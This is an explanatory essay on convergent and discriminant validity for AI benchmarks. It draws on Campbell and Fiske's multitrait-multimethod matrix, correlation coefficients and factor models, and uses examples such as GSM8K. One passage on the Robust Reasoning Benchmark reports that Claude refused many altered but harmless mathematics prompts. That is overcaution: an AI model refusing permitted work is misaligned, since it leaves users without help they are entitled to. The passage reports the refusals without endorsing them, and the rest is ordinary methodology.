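# Convergent validity as a test of machine-learning benchmarks

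## Benchmarks, constructs and validity

Convergent validity is a concept from psychological measurement, based on the expectation that two sound measures of the same thing will agree. For example, people who score high on one good test of anxiety should tend to score high on another. Machine-learning researchers use the concept to check benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare AI models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly. Agreement is evidence that the benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure. The strength of that evidence is harder to judge, because two benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to reasoning and can disagree even when both are sound.

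A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers must adopt the test as its shared way of comparing methods. They trace benchmarking to computer purchasing, and to a 1962 series of reports that compared rival vendors' machines on sample tasks. From the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored work on speech recognition and machine translation in which every competitor used the same data and a referee scored the results. Those tasks were narrow, so a good score on speech transcription meant that the system could transcribe speech. Later benchmarks had much broader labels, such as "general language understanding", and the gap between what the items tested and what the label described became a problem.

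GSM8K, for example, is a collection of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), when even the largest language models did poorly on them. In one problem, quoted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total, 72. Contract workers wrote the problems, and a problem was included only if another worker's answer matched the writer's. About 1,000 of the problems serve as the test. The usual scoring rule is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its final number is correct, and a model's score is the share of problems it gets right.

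People use that share to learn about the model's mathematical ability, which is a construct: an ability or tendency that a test is meant to reveal and that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the idea by comparing height with socioeconomic status. A ruler measures a person's height, with some error, but no instrument measures socioeconomic status, so researchers have to infer it from income, wealth, education and occupation. Any one of these can be badly misleading. For example, an artist may have a small income but a large fortune. Researchers also have to infer mathematical ability from what they can observe.

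A GSM8K score can understate or overstate a model's mathematical ability. A model that reasons well may still miss a word problem because it misreads "half as many" or makes an arithmetic error. It may also get the answer without the ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, note that scores drop significantly on newly written problems of the GSM8K type. They take this as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that test problems or close variants of them were in the models' training data. Scoring only the final answer can also give full credit to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out.

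More recently, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, after applying 13 mechanical alterations to the text. Frontier models mostly handled the changes, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Among models with openly available weights, average accuracy fell by up to 54%. The mathematics had not changed, so these models' original scores must have depended partly on familiar text. However, some of the drop may reflect the extra work of deciphering the altered text rather than weakness at mathematics.

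Broader claims about what a benchmark score shows also need more support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a modest inference that the system could also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but a much larger one, from the same score, that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

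### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. It depends on both the test and the group of test-takers. Suppose the true scores of the models in a comparison have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. Squaring both gives variances of 400 and 25, so the reliability is 400/425, or 0.94. If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same benchmark with the same error would have a reliability of 25/50, or 0.5.

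In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on the 2024 AIME, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the model's chance choices as it writes. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. The exam has only 30 problems, so a single question moves the score by more than three points, compared with about a tenth of a point on GSM8K. Averaging ten runs removed much of the instability. Noise also affects comparisons between benchmarks, because unreliable scores lower any correlation computed from them. Statisticians have a correction for this effect.

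Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people take the scores to mean. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is perfectly reliable but wrong. A model that has memorised GSM8K will get about the same high score on each run, even if it can't solve new problems. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to freedom from bias. They stress that validity comes in degrees and needs argument because no single check is conclusive.

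Psychologists distinguish several kinds, and GSM8K can illustrate them all.

A benchmark has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the domain. GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, is a reasonable sample of grade-school word problems but a poor sample of mathematics as a whole, since it contains no proofs.

Criterion validity is the agreement of test scores with an outside standard that people already accept. For GSM8K, the standard might be the marks that experienced teachers give to the models' full written solutions. Cronbach and Meehl call the validity concurrent if the researcher collects the test score and the criterion at the same time, and predictive if the criterion comes later. GSM8K scores would have predictive validity if they predicted how accurately the same models calculated customers' invoices after deployment.

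Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct. Cronbach and Meehl argue that it must be investigated whenever no criterion or defined body of content is fully adequate to the quality being measured. This applies to mathematical reasoning, since there is no complete list of its contents and no perfect measure of it to compare with GSM8K. Researchers therefore have to ask whether models' scores differ because the models reason differently or because they differ in reading, arithmetic or memory.

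Textbooks and papers classify these kinds of validity differently. Salaudeen and colleagues keep content and criterion validity separate from construct validity, while Jacobs and Wallach include content and predictive validity among seven aspects of construct validity. Both treat convergent validity as part of construct validity. Convergent validity is the evidence a measure gains from agreeing with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is the evidence it gains from agreeing less with measures of different constructs. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed how to examine the two together using this matrix, a table of correlations.

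Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies convergent validity to benchmarks. MATH is a set of competition problems, and FrontierMath is a much harder set of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on MATH should also do better than average on FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with history trivia scores as with FrontierMath scores, there would be little reason to speak of a specifically mathematical ability.

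### Models, benchmarks and correlation

Tests of convergent validity start from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Psychologists use the same table with people in the rows. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, assembled one with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. Older tables tend to have more models or fewer benchmarks. By their count, the HELM project covers 142 models on 51 benchmarks, and the OpenLLM Leaderboard covers 4,576 models on six. Checking whether two benchmarks agree means comparing their columns, and 56 columns make 1,540 pairs.

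The models in a table of benchmark scores differ somewhat from the people in a psychologist's sample. Kearns observes that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the stock of models changes far faster than any human population. A correlation therefore describes the models in the table, and it is unclear how well it will hold for next year's models.

The usual summary of agreement is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 (opposite order) and 1 (perfect agreement), with values near 0 where the columns have no consistent relation. Three coefficients are in common use. Take five invented models and two invented benchmarks, X and Y:

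| Model | Score on X | Rank on X | Score on Y | Rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 64 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation works on the scores themselves. For each model, take its distance from the average on X and its distance from the average on Y, and multiply the two. Add up the products, then divide by a term that removes the units:

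r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 70 and 40. The products add up to 1,280 and the divisor is about 1,397, so r is 0.92. Y is much harder than X, but this does not affect r, which measures only how closely the scores follow a straight line, whatever their level.

The Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. When there are no ties it reduces to a shortcut, in which d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

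ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Four models are one place apart and model C has not moved, so Σd² is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The Kendall correlation compares how X and Y order each pair of models. Five models make ten pairs. X and Y rank eight of them in the same order and two (A and B, D and E) in opposite orders. Kendall's coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

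The same five models yield a Pearson correlation of 0.92, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 and a Kendall correlation of 0.6, so readers need to know which coefficient is being reported. Pearson is highest here because both reversals on Y are between models only four points apart, and such small gaps lower it only slightly. The rank coefficients treat a reversal of four points the same as a reversal of forty. However, they are less affected by outliers. One model far ahead of or far behind the rest can dominate a Pearson correlation, but in the ranks it is only first or last. Desai and colleagues use Spearman.

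### Measurement theory in machine learning

None of this was common knowledge among people who built benchmarks. In a 2019 paper on fairness, Jacobs and Wallach found measurement modelling "largely missing" from computer science, and they assumed in their footnotes that many readers had never heard of it. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But people with poor access to doctors run up lower costs for the same illness, so the software passed over many Black patients. Jacobs and Wallach propose writing down the assumptions that link the construct to the data, then testing them with the checks on reliability and validity that social scientists already had.

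Two years later, Raji and colleagues made the same kind of criticism of benchmarks, arguing that no finite collection of pictures or sentences could represent vision or language understanding in general. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, then extended the framework to generative AI. They argue that researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea to a test without first explicitly defining what the test should measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' answers.

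Bean and colleagues tried to measure how far benchmark makers had absorbed these ideas. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. After reading these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 articles, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each article, the reviewers recorded the definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure, the methods for choosing items and scoring answers, and the arguments supporting the article's claims.

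Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers on a sample of 46 papers averaged 0.52 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it describes academic practice up to 2024.

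Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a benchmark should explain how it resembles and differs from existing evaluations of similar phenomena, since convergent and discriminant validity "help clarify what each benchmark actually tests". Of the articles they reviewed, 35.2% made some comparison with similar benchmarks. Such a comparison need not involve a correlation, or even scores. For example, they credit GSM8K with a description of how its problems differ from earlier sets in quality and scale.

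## Convergent and discriminant validity as psychologists defined them

Some qualities, or constructs, such as anxiety, have no perfect measure to serve as a standard. Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test of such a construct by whether its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. They called the theory a nomological network, meaning a set of connected laws. Some of the laws relate constructs to each other, and others relate constructs to things people can observe. Without the laws about observable things, the theory would make no testable predictions.

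Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition. In further imagined results, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, another test of proneness to anxiety. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes academic ambition an unlikely explanation.

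Psychologists now call the correlation of 0.68 convergent evidence. It is only one of several predictions in the network. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if two tests of the same construct do not correlate, either test or the idea of the construct may be wrong, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

The network was a way of thinking about evidence, but it did not include a procedure. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as partly an attempt to give researchers a practical method.

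### Why the methods must differ

In the matrix that Campbell and Fiske devised, a trait is a construct on which people differ, and a method is a way of measuring it, such as a questionnaire or ratings by colleagues. For benchmarks, the method is the format, meaning how the questions are presented and how the answers are scored.

Every test combines a trait with a method, and both affect the scores. A questionnaire about anxiety, for instance, partly reflects how readily people agree with statements of any kind. A second questionnaire would reflect the same habit, so the two sets of scores could correlate even if neither questionnaire measured anxiety well. The habit has no obvious effect on how much people sweat, so a correlation between a questionnaire and a measure of sweating would be better evidence that the questionnaire measures anxiety.

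Campbell and Fiske compare measuring something with two methods to seeing with two eyes. Someone looking into a specially distorted room with one eye cannot tell its shape, because many rooms of different shapes would cast the same image on the retina. Opening the other eye rules out most of them. Similarly, a second method rules out many explanations of the scores from the first.

This departed from the physicist Percy Bridgman's 1927 argument that each set of measuring operations defines its own concept and strictly needs its own name. On that view, two different tests could never measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske required only some agreement between methods, since they expected each method to affect the scores in its own way.

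Campbell and Fiske found that the method of measurement often had a large effect on scores. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. One likely reason is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects the rating of every trait. However, the word-association scores for courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28, which would have kept their correlation with any other measure low.

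### Why measures of different traits must agree less

Two very different methods may agree because both measure something broader than the trait in question. Campbell and Fiske observe that anyone who proposes a new construct means to distinguish it from constructs already in use. If the measures don't support that distinction, the new construct doesn't warrant a separate name, however well its measures agree.

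Their classic case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 together with a test of mental alertness from the same university. Three of the social intelligence subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states. They correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, which on its own looks like modest evidence of a shared trait. The same three subtests correlated between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness. They had at least as much in common with ordinary intelligence as with each other, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

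Discriminant evidence is also harder to complete, because nobody can show that a trait differs from every other trait, whereas agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence. Campbell and Fiske expected a measure of social poise to be easy to distinguish from interest in the arts. Comparing it with leadership, which resembles social poise much more closely, would be a harder test.

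### The matrix and its four criteria

A multitrait-multimethod matrix contains the correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In the invented example below, the traits are mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge, and each has one multiple-choice benchmark and one free-answer benchmark.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free answer | Knowledge, free answer |
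|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.74 | (0.90) | | |
| Reasoning, free answer | **0.65** | 0.49 | (0.90) | |
| Knowledge, free answer | 0.49 | **0.65** | 0.74 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The bold numbers are the convergent correlations, which are between benchmarks that measure the same construct in different formats. Benchmarks that measure different constructs in the same format correlate at 0.74, and those that share neither construct nor format correlate at 0.49.

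Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria to such a table. The first, convergent validity, requires the convergent correlations to be significantly different from zero and large enough to justify examining validity further. Both are 0.65, so the benchmarks pass. Even with only 20 models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation above 0.44 or below −0.44 only about one time in twenty.

The remaining criteria concern discriminant validity. The second criterion requires a measure to correlate more strongly with the other measure of its own construct than with any measure that shares neither its construct nor its format. The multiple-choice reasoning benchmark passes because it correlates 0.65 with free-answer reasoning and 0.49 with free-answer knowledge. The other three benchmarks pass by the same margin. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests frequently failed this seemingly obvious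 requirement.

Under the third criterion, a measure should also correlate more strongly with the other measure of its construct than with measures of different constructs that use the same format. All four benchmarks in the example fail, because the correlation between benchmarks of the same construct is 0.65, while the correlation between benchmarks of different constructs in the same format is 0.74. For instance, models' results on multiple-choice reasoning correlate more strongly with their results on multiple-choice knowledge than with their results on free-answer reasoning.

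The fourth criterion is that the pattern of correlations among the constructs should be the same whichever methods are used to measure them. Campbell and Fiske illustrate it with made-up data on three traits, A, B and C. A and B correlate 0.51 when both are measured by the first method, but only 0.22 when one of them is measured by the second. In both cases, A and B correlate more strongly with each other than either does with C.

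The four invented benchmarks can't be tested against this criterion because they cover only two constructs. Each part of the table shows only how reasoning relates to knowledge, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding a third construct, such as coding, would make the test possible. If reasoning then correlated more strongly with coding than with knowledge in both formats, that would count in the benchmarks' favour.

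The reasoning benchmarks can still be useful despite failing the third criterion. Campbell and Fiske thought that such failures were probably typical of research on individual differences. One of their examples, which uses real data collected by H. S. Conrad, closely resembles the invented matrix. Conrad tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with both verbal and pictorial items. Measures of the same knowledge in different forms correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, while measures of different knowledge in the same form correlated at 0.63 and 0.64. When both knowledge and form differed, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.45.

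Even the lowest of these correlations are well above zero, and Campbell and Fiske thought nobody could tell why from this matrix alone. One possible reason is that people with experience in industrial workshops may know more about both machinery and electricity. Another is that the verbal and pictorial tests both used multiple-choice questions and machine-read answer sheets, so skill at such tests could have raised all the scores together. The 0.49 in the invented matrix is ambiguous in the same way. The gap between 0.65 and 0.49 is safer evidence, because it reflects how much more strongly two benchmarks correlate when they share a construct.

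A researcher who published only the 0.65 would leave all this out. Campbell and Fiske complained that most studies reported such isolated fragments, and suspected that validity looked better in the journals than it was.

Psychologists still use the criteria, although Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list several weaknesses. The original procedure uses raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and has no formal test of whether one set of correlations is really higher than another. Marsh and colleagues therefore estimate the correlations with a statistical model that allows for measurement error, and test each comparison for significance.

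One study tried this on 18,047 eighth-grade students from four countries. The traits included students' interest in a subject and their confidence in it, and five school subjects served as the methods. The data easily passed the second criterion, since the same trait in different subjects correlated 0.43 on average, against 0.15 for different traits in different subjects. The average margin on the third criterion was only 0.04, and there was no margin in mathematics.

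School subjects are not methods in the ordinary sense, which points to another weakness. The line between trait and method depends on the researcher's purpose, as Campbell and Fiske accepted. A habit of agreeing with every statement is a nuisance to someone measuring anxiety but is exactly what someone studying acquiescence wants to measure. In the invented matrix, a researcher who wanted to measure skill at multiple-choice questions would treat 0.74 as the convergent correlation and 0.65 as the comparison, which would meet the third criterion. Marsh and colleagues note that a gain on this criterion under one reading is always an equal loss under the other.

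### Reliability, concurrent validity and predictive validity

All of these involve correlating two sets of scores, as convergent validity does. They differ from it in where the second set comes from and why the researcher wants it.

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Many comparisons fall between these extremes. Running the multiple-choice reasoning benchmark twice on the same models measures reliability. Correlating one half of its questions with the other half also measures reliability, but is slightly closer to a test of validity because the questions are not identical. Correlating the benchmark with the free-answer benchmark tests convergent validity. In the invented matrix, the correlation is 0.90 for reliability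 and 0.65 for convergent validity.

Two benchmarks with near-identical questions and the same scoring rule therefore provide little evidence of convergent validity, even if they have different names and makers. Their agreement mostly shows that the measurement is repeatable.

Concurrent validity differs from convergent validity in that it compares a new test with a measure already accepted as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a multiple-choice spelling test that a school might use in place of dictation. The two methods differ, as convergent validity requires, but the school already accepts dictation, so a poor correlation counts against the new test. Neither of two reasoning benchmarks is presumed correct in this way, so a poor correlation counts equally against both.

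Psychologists can come to trust a test more than the judgments they first checked it against. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments. Cronbach and Meehl remark that by the 1950s, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for what had distorted the teachers' opinion.

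Predictive validity is the extent to which one measure predicts another taken later, and unlike convergent validity, it does not require the two measures to reflect the same construct. An employer may use a test with blocks to choose workers without caring whether they can handle blocks, as long as the scores predict job performance. A benchmark could likewise predict how useful a model will be to a law firm without measuring legal reasoning, for example because the benchmark and the firm's work both require careful reading.

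### How high a convergent correlation must be

In *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results* (2012), the management researchers Carlson and Herdman recommended convergent correlations above 0.70. Black, Humphrey and colleagues refer to the same level in *Mental Health and Well-being Measures for Mean Comparison and Screening in Adolescents* (2023), which compares nine measures completed by 37,149 young people in England. Both teams worry that researchers often substitute one measure for another, which may change their results.

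Some algebra shows how different the results can be. If measures X and Y correlate at c, and X correlates at a with some third variable, then Y's correlation with that variable can lie anywhere in the range

ac ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − c²)]

Suppose that two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.70 and that the first correlates at 0.50 with success at programming work. The second benchmark's correlation with programming success could be anything from −0.27 to 0.97, though values near the ends are unlikely in practice. If the benchmarks correlated at 0.90, the range would be 0.07 to 0.83. Because the range narrows gradually as the correlation between the benchmarks rises, the formula provides no particular reason to use 0.70 as a cutoff.

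Other researchers set the threshold much lower. *Criterion scores, construct validity and reliability of a web-based instrument*, which validates a test of physiotherapists' clinical reasoning, cites 0.45 as an accepted standard for a high correlation but adds that no cut-off is established. *Are the EQ-5D-5L and EQ-HWB-9 valid instruments for measuring informal carer outcomes* counts correlations of 0.31 or higher as convergent evidence. The 0.65 in the invented matrix would meet both standards but not Carlson and Herdman's.

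Trochim's only firm rule in *Convergent & Discriminant Validity* is that convergent correlations should be higher than discriminant ones. Campbell and Fiske discuss two results that support this position. In a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, trainees' ratings of their own seriousness correlated 0.31 with their teammates' ratings of it. Campbell and Fiske counted seriousness among the most valid traits in the study because neither the self-ratings nor the teammates' ratings of it correlated above 0.24 with the other group's ratings of any different trait. Two of the social intelligence subtests also correlated 0.31, but this was part of the evidence against the construct because both subtests were more closely related to mental alertness than to each other.

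A fixed threshold would also favor measures that use similar methods. Two multiple-choice benchmarks are usually more likely to reach a correlation of 0.70 than a multiple-choice benchmark and a set of expert judgments, although agreement between the latter two would be more informative. Unreliable scores also lower the correlation, as does a sample of people or models that differ little on the trait.

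Cronbach and Meehl had already warned against looking for a single coefficient of construct validity, and thought that researchers could usually hope only for upper and lower limits. Their example is a test of creativity, which the theory defines as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, about 36% does reflect creativity. The true share is therefore between 36% and 84%. Even the lower limit is tentative, because the test and the laboratory task may have something other than creativity in common.

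Instead of using a threshold, researchers can predict which measures should correlate and how strongly. The physiotherapy paper cites a rule that convergent validity is satisfactory if at least 75% of such predictions come true. Making the predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result, but the rule is easy to satisfy if the predictions are weak.

Statistical significance is a weaker standard. In a sample as large as the English survey of young people, a correlation of about 0.01 would be significant, though far too small to suggest that two measures have much in common. A lack of significant correlations can still be informative. In *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, Hill, Kern and White (2014) compared seven measures that researchers had used for overconfidence in chief executives, including favourable press coverage, pay relative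 to the next-best-paid executive, and failure to cash in valuable stock options. Among the heads of 94 large American companies, only six of the 21 correlations between them were significant, and the highest was 0.55.

All six correlations were among only four of the measures: press coverage, recent share performance, company investment and unexercised stock options. These could easily rise together at a successful company, whatever its chief executive is like. Without measures of some other construct, such as company success, a researcher cannot tell whether the correlations reflect success or overconfidence.

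Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when measures fail to converge: none of them captures the trait, only some do, or the trait is not a single thing. To help decide between these, Hill and colleagues asked 45 academics to sort descriptions of the seven measures by what they appeared to reflect. The academics judged none of the measures adequate for overconfidence, which favours the first explanation.

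## The argument from agreement to validity, premise by premise

Tests of convergent validity start from the prediction that two benchmarks, X and Y, will rank models alike if both validly measure reasoning. The conclusions a researcher can draw from agreement or disagreement depend on several further assumptions.

### Disagreement

If the rankings disagree, the prediction has failed, so something behind it must be false. X or Y may not measure reasoning. But the prediction also depended on several other assumptions:

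- X and Y are about the same construct. Two benchmark makers may both write "reasoning" and mean different things by it.
- The construct is a single dimension and not a composite of unrelated parts, so that one model can simply have more of it than another.
- The models differ enough in the construct, and neither benchmark is so easy or so hard that most models get about the same score.
- The scores are reliable.
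- Nothing else affects one ranking much more than the other. For example, some developers may have trained their models on tasks like those in X but not on tasks like those in Y.
- The researcher ran both benchmarks in a way that let every model show what it can do.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which of these has failed, as Cronbach and Meehl warned about psychological tests. Desai and colleagues add that two reasoning benchmarks may correlate weakly because each reflects a different but reasonable idea of reasoning.

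Assumptions that are each likely to be true may be much less likely to all be true. If each of the six had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%, so two valid benchmarks could easily disagree.

Researchers can check some of the assumptions separately. Before comparing different benchmarks, Desai and colleagues dropped four on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one. They also compared their rankings with the HELM project's on 14 benchmarks that both had used, so that the construct was the same in each comparison. The rankings correlated 0.74 on average for ten of the benchmarks but only 0.25 for the other four, which required free answers that exactly matched a set label. Only HELM's prompts included worked examples, which probably led the models to format their answers differently.

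The comparison was rough because only three models appeared in both projects. With three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Still, the four low correlations were probably not due to the constructs. Desai and colleagues left these benchmarks out of their main analysis.

### Agreement

Valid benchmarks should agree, but benchmarks that agree are not necessarily valid. Agreement is stronger evidence of validity when invalid benchmarks would be unlikely to agree. Suppose that two benchmarks would agree 90% of the time if they measured reasoning, and that a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that they do. If benchmarks that failed to measure reasoning would agree only 10% of the time, then seeing agreement should raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to 90%. If such benchmarks would agree 80% of the time, it should raise that confidence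 only to 53%.

Many benchmarks may be likely to agree whatever they measure, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Two benchmarks may also agree because they share a format or a flaw. Two sets of long word problems, for example, might both mainly measure reading, and would then agree very well. Agreement therefore supports validity only if nothing else that the benchmarks share explains it.

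### A score as a sum of parts

Researchers can use a simple statistical model to calculate how much each shared influence adds to a correlation. The model treats a score as the sum of four parts. Three are due to the construct, the format and general ability, the single dimension that accounts for why machine-learning models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. The fourth is everything the benchmark shares with no other, such as chance and the peculiarities of its questions.

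Suppose that the construct, general ability and skill at the format each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. Suppose also that all four parts are independent, so that a model's skill at multiple-choice questions, for example, provides no information about its general ability. A score on a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark might then be

score = 0.4 × reasoning + 0.7 × general ability + 0.5 × multiple-choice skill + unshared part

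The three multipliers are called loadings. A loading of 0.4 means that the score rises by 0.4 when reasoning rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes. The variances of independent parts add, and each part contributes the square of its loading. Reasoning contributes 0.16, general ability 0.49 and format 0.25, for a total of 0.90. If the unshared part has a variance of 0.10, the score has a variance of 1.

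If all four benchmarks have these same loadings, the invented matrix of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks follows from them. When two sets of scores each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is the average, across models, of the product of each model's two scores. Each score is a sum of parts, so multiplying two scores gives the product of every part of one with every part of the other. Products of independent parts average zero. The correlation is therefore the sum of one term for each part the two benchmarks share, and each term is the product of their loadings on that part.

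| What the two benchmarks share | Sum | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Construct, general ability and format | 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.25 | 0.90 |
| General ability and format | 0.49 + 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Construct and general ability | 0.16 + 0.49 | 0.65 |
| General ability only | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The 0.90 appeared in the matrix as a reliability. Two runs of the same benchmark share everything except chance, so the reliability is 0.90 if the part they don't share is entirely chance.

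The construct supplies only 0.16, or about a quarter, of the convergent correlation of 0.65 between benchmarks that share it, and general ability supplies the rest. A researcher could not work out this split from the 0.65 alone. Two benchmarks would also correlate at 0.65 if each had a loading of about 0.81 on general ability and none on reasoning, or about 0.81 on reasoning and none on general ability.

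Comparing the reasoning benchmarks with knowledge benchmarks in a different format would distinguish these cases, provided that both sets depended equally on general ability. The correlation between reasoning and knowledge would be 0.49 with the original loadings, 0.65 if only general ability mattered, and 0 if general ability did not matter. Subtracting this correlation from the convergent correlation gives the construct's contribution, which is why Campbell and Fiske insisted on discriminant evidence.

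Even a correct estimate of 0.16 doesn't show how good each benchmark is, because 0.16 is the product of two loadings. Both could be 0.4, or X's could be 0.8 and Y's 0.2. A third reasoning benchmark, Z, would help to distinguish these cases. Suppose the construct contributes 0.16 to the correlation between X and Y, 0.40 to the correlation between X and Z, and 0.10 to the correlation between Y and Z. The square of X's loading is then 0.16 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 0.64, so the loadings are 0.8 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.5 for Z, which makes Y the weak benchmark.

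Kearns gives the general form of the model, which statisticians call a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is the list of its levels on the underlying factors, L is a table of loadings and e is error. In an exploratory analysis, a computer estimates every loading from the scores. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero in advance, for example by assuming that a history benchmark does not depend on mathematical skill. Convergent validity requires two mathematics benchmarks to have positive loadings on the mathematical factor, and discriminant validity requires the history benchmark to have a lower loading on that factor.

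The parts are independent partly by definition. If general ability covers whatever nearly all benchmarks share, then "reasoning" in the equation is only what reasoning benchmarks share beyond that. Someone who thinks good reasoning is a large part of what makes a model good at most tasks could reasonably credit some of the 0.49 to reasoning as well. The correlations would be the same under either description, so they can't be used to choose between the two.

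### Correlations and causes

A loading can be read as a causal claim that a model's score would rise if the model became better at reasoning and nothing else about it changed. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue for a causal definition of validity, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this definition, correlation with another test is not part of what makes a test valid.

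Two measurements can correlate without measuring the same thing. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning, as observed from the ground, are closely correlated because both depend on the discharge's power and distance. But a microphone that records the thunder does not measure brightness. A valid measurement can also fail to correlate with others. If a set of rods are all the same length, a ruler still measures them correctly, but its readings cannot correlate with anything. Similarly, two sound reasoning benchmarks would have little reason to correlate among models that reasoned equally well and had the same general ability.

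The definition also makes validity yes-or-no, whereas Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. Strictly speaking, a benchmark is valid in the causal sense whether its loading on reasoning is 0.4 or 0.01. Anyone choosing a benchmark would still need to know how strongly reasoning affects its scores.

Correlations are still useful even though the objection is right about what validity means, because they are evidence about causes. Models' scores on X do not normally cause their scores on Y. If the scores correlate more than chance would explain, then either something affects both or the choice of models has produced the pattern. Comparing correlations can narrow down the common cause. In the invented matrix, general ability affects all four benchmarks equally, so it cannot explain why two reasoning benchmarks in different formats correlate at 0.65 when reasoning and knowledge correlate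 at 0.49.

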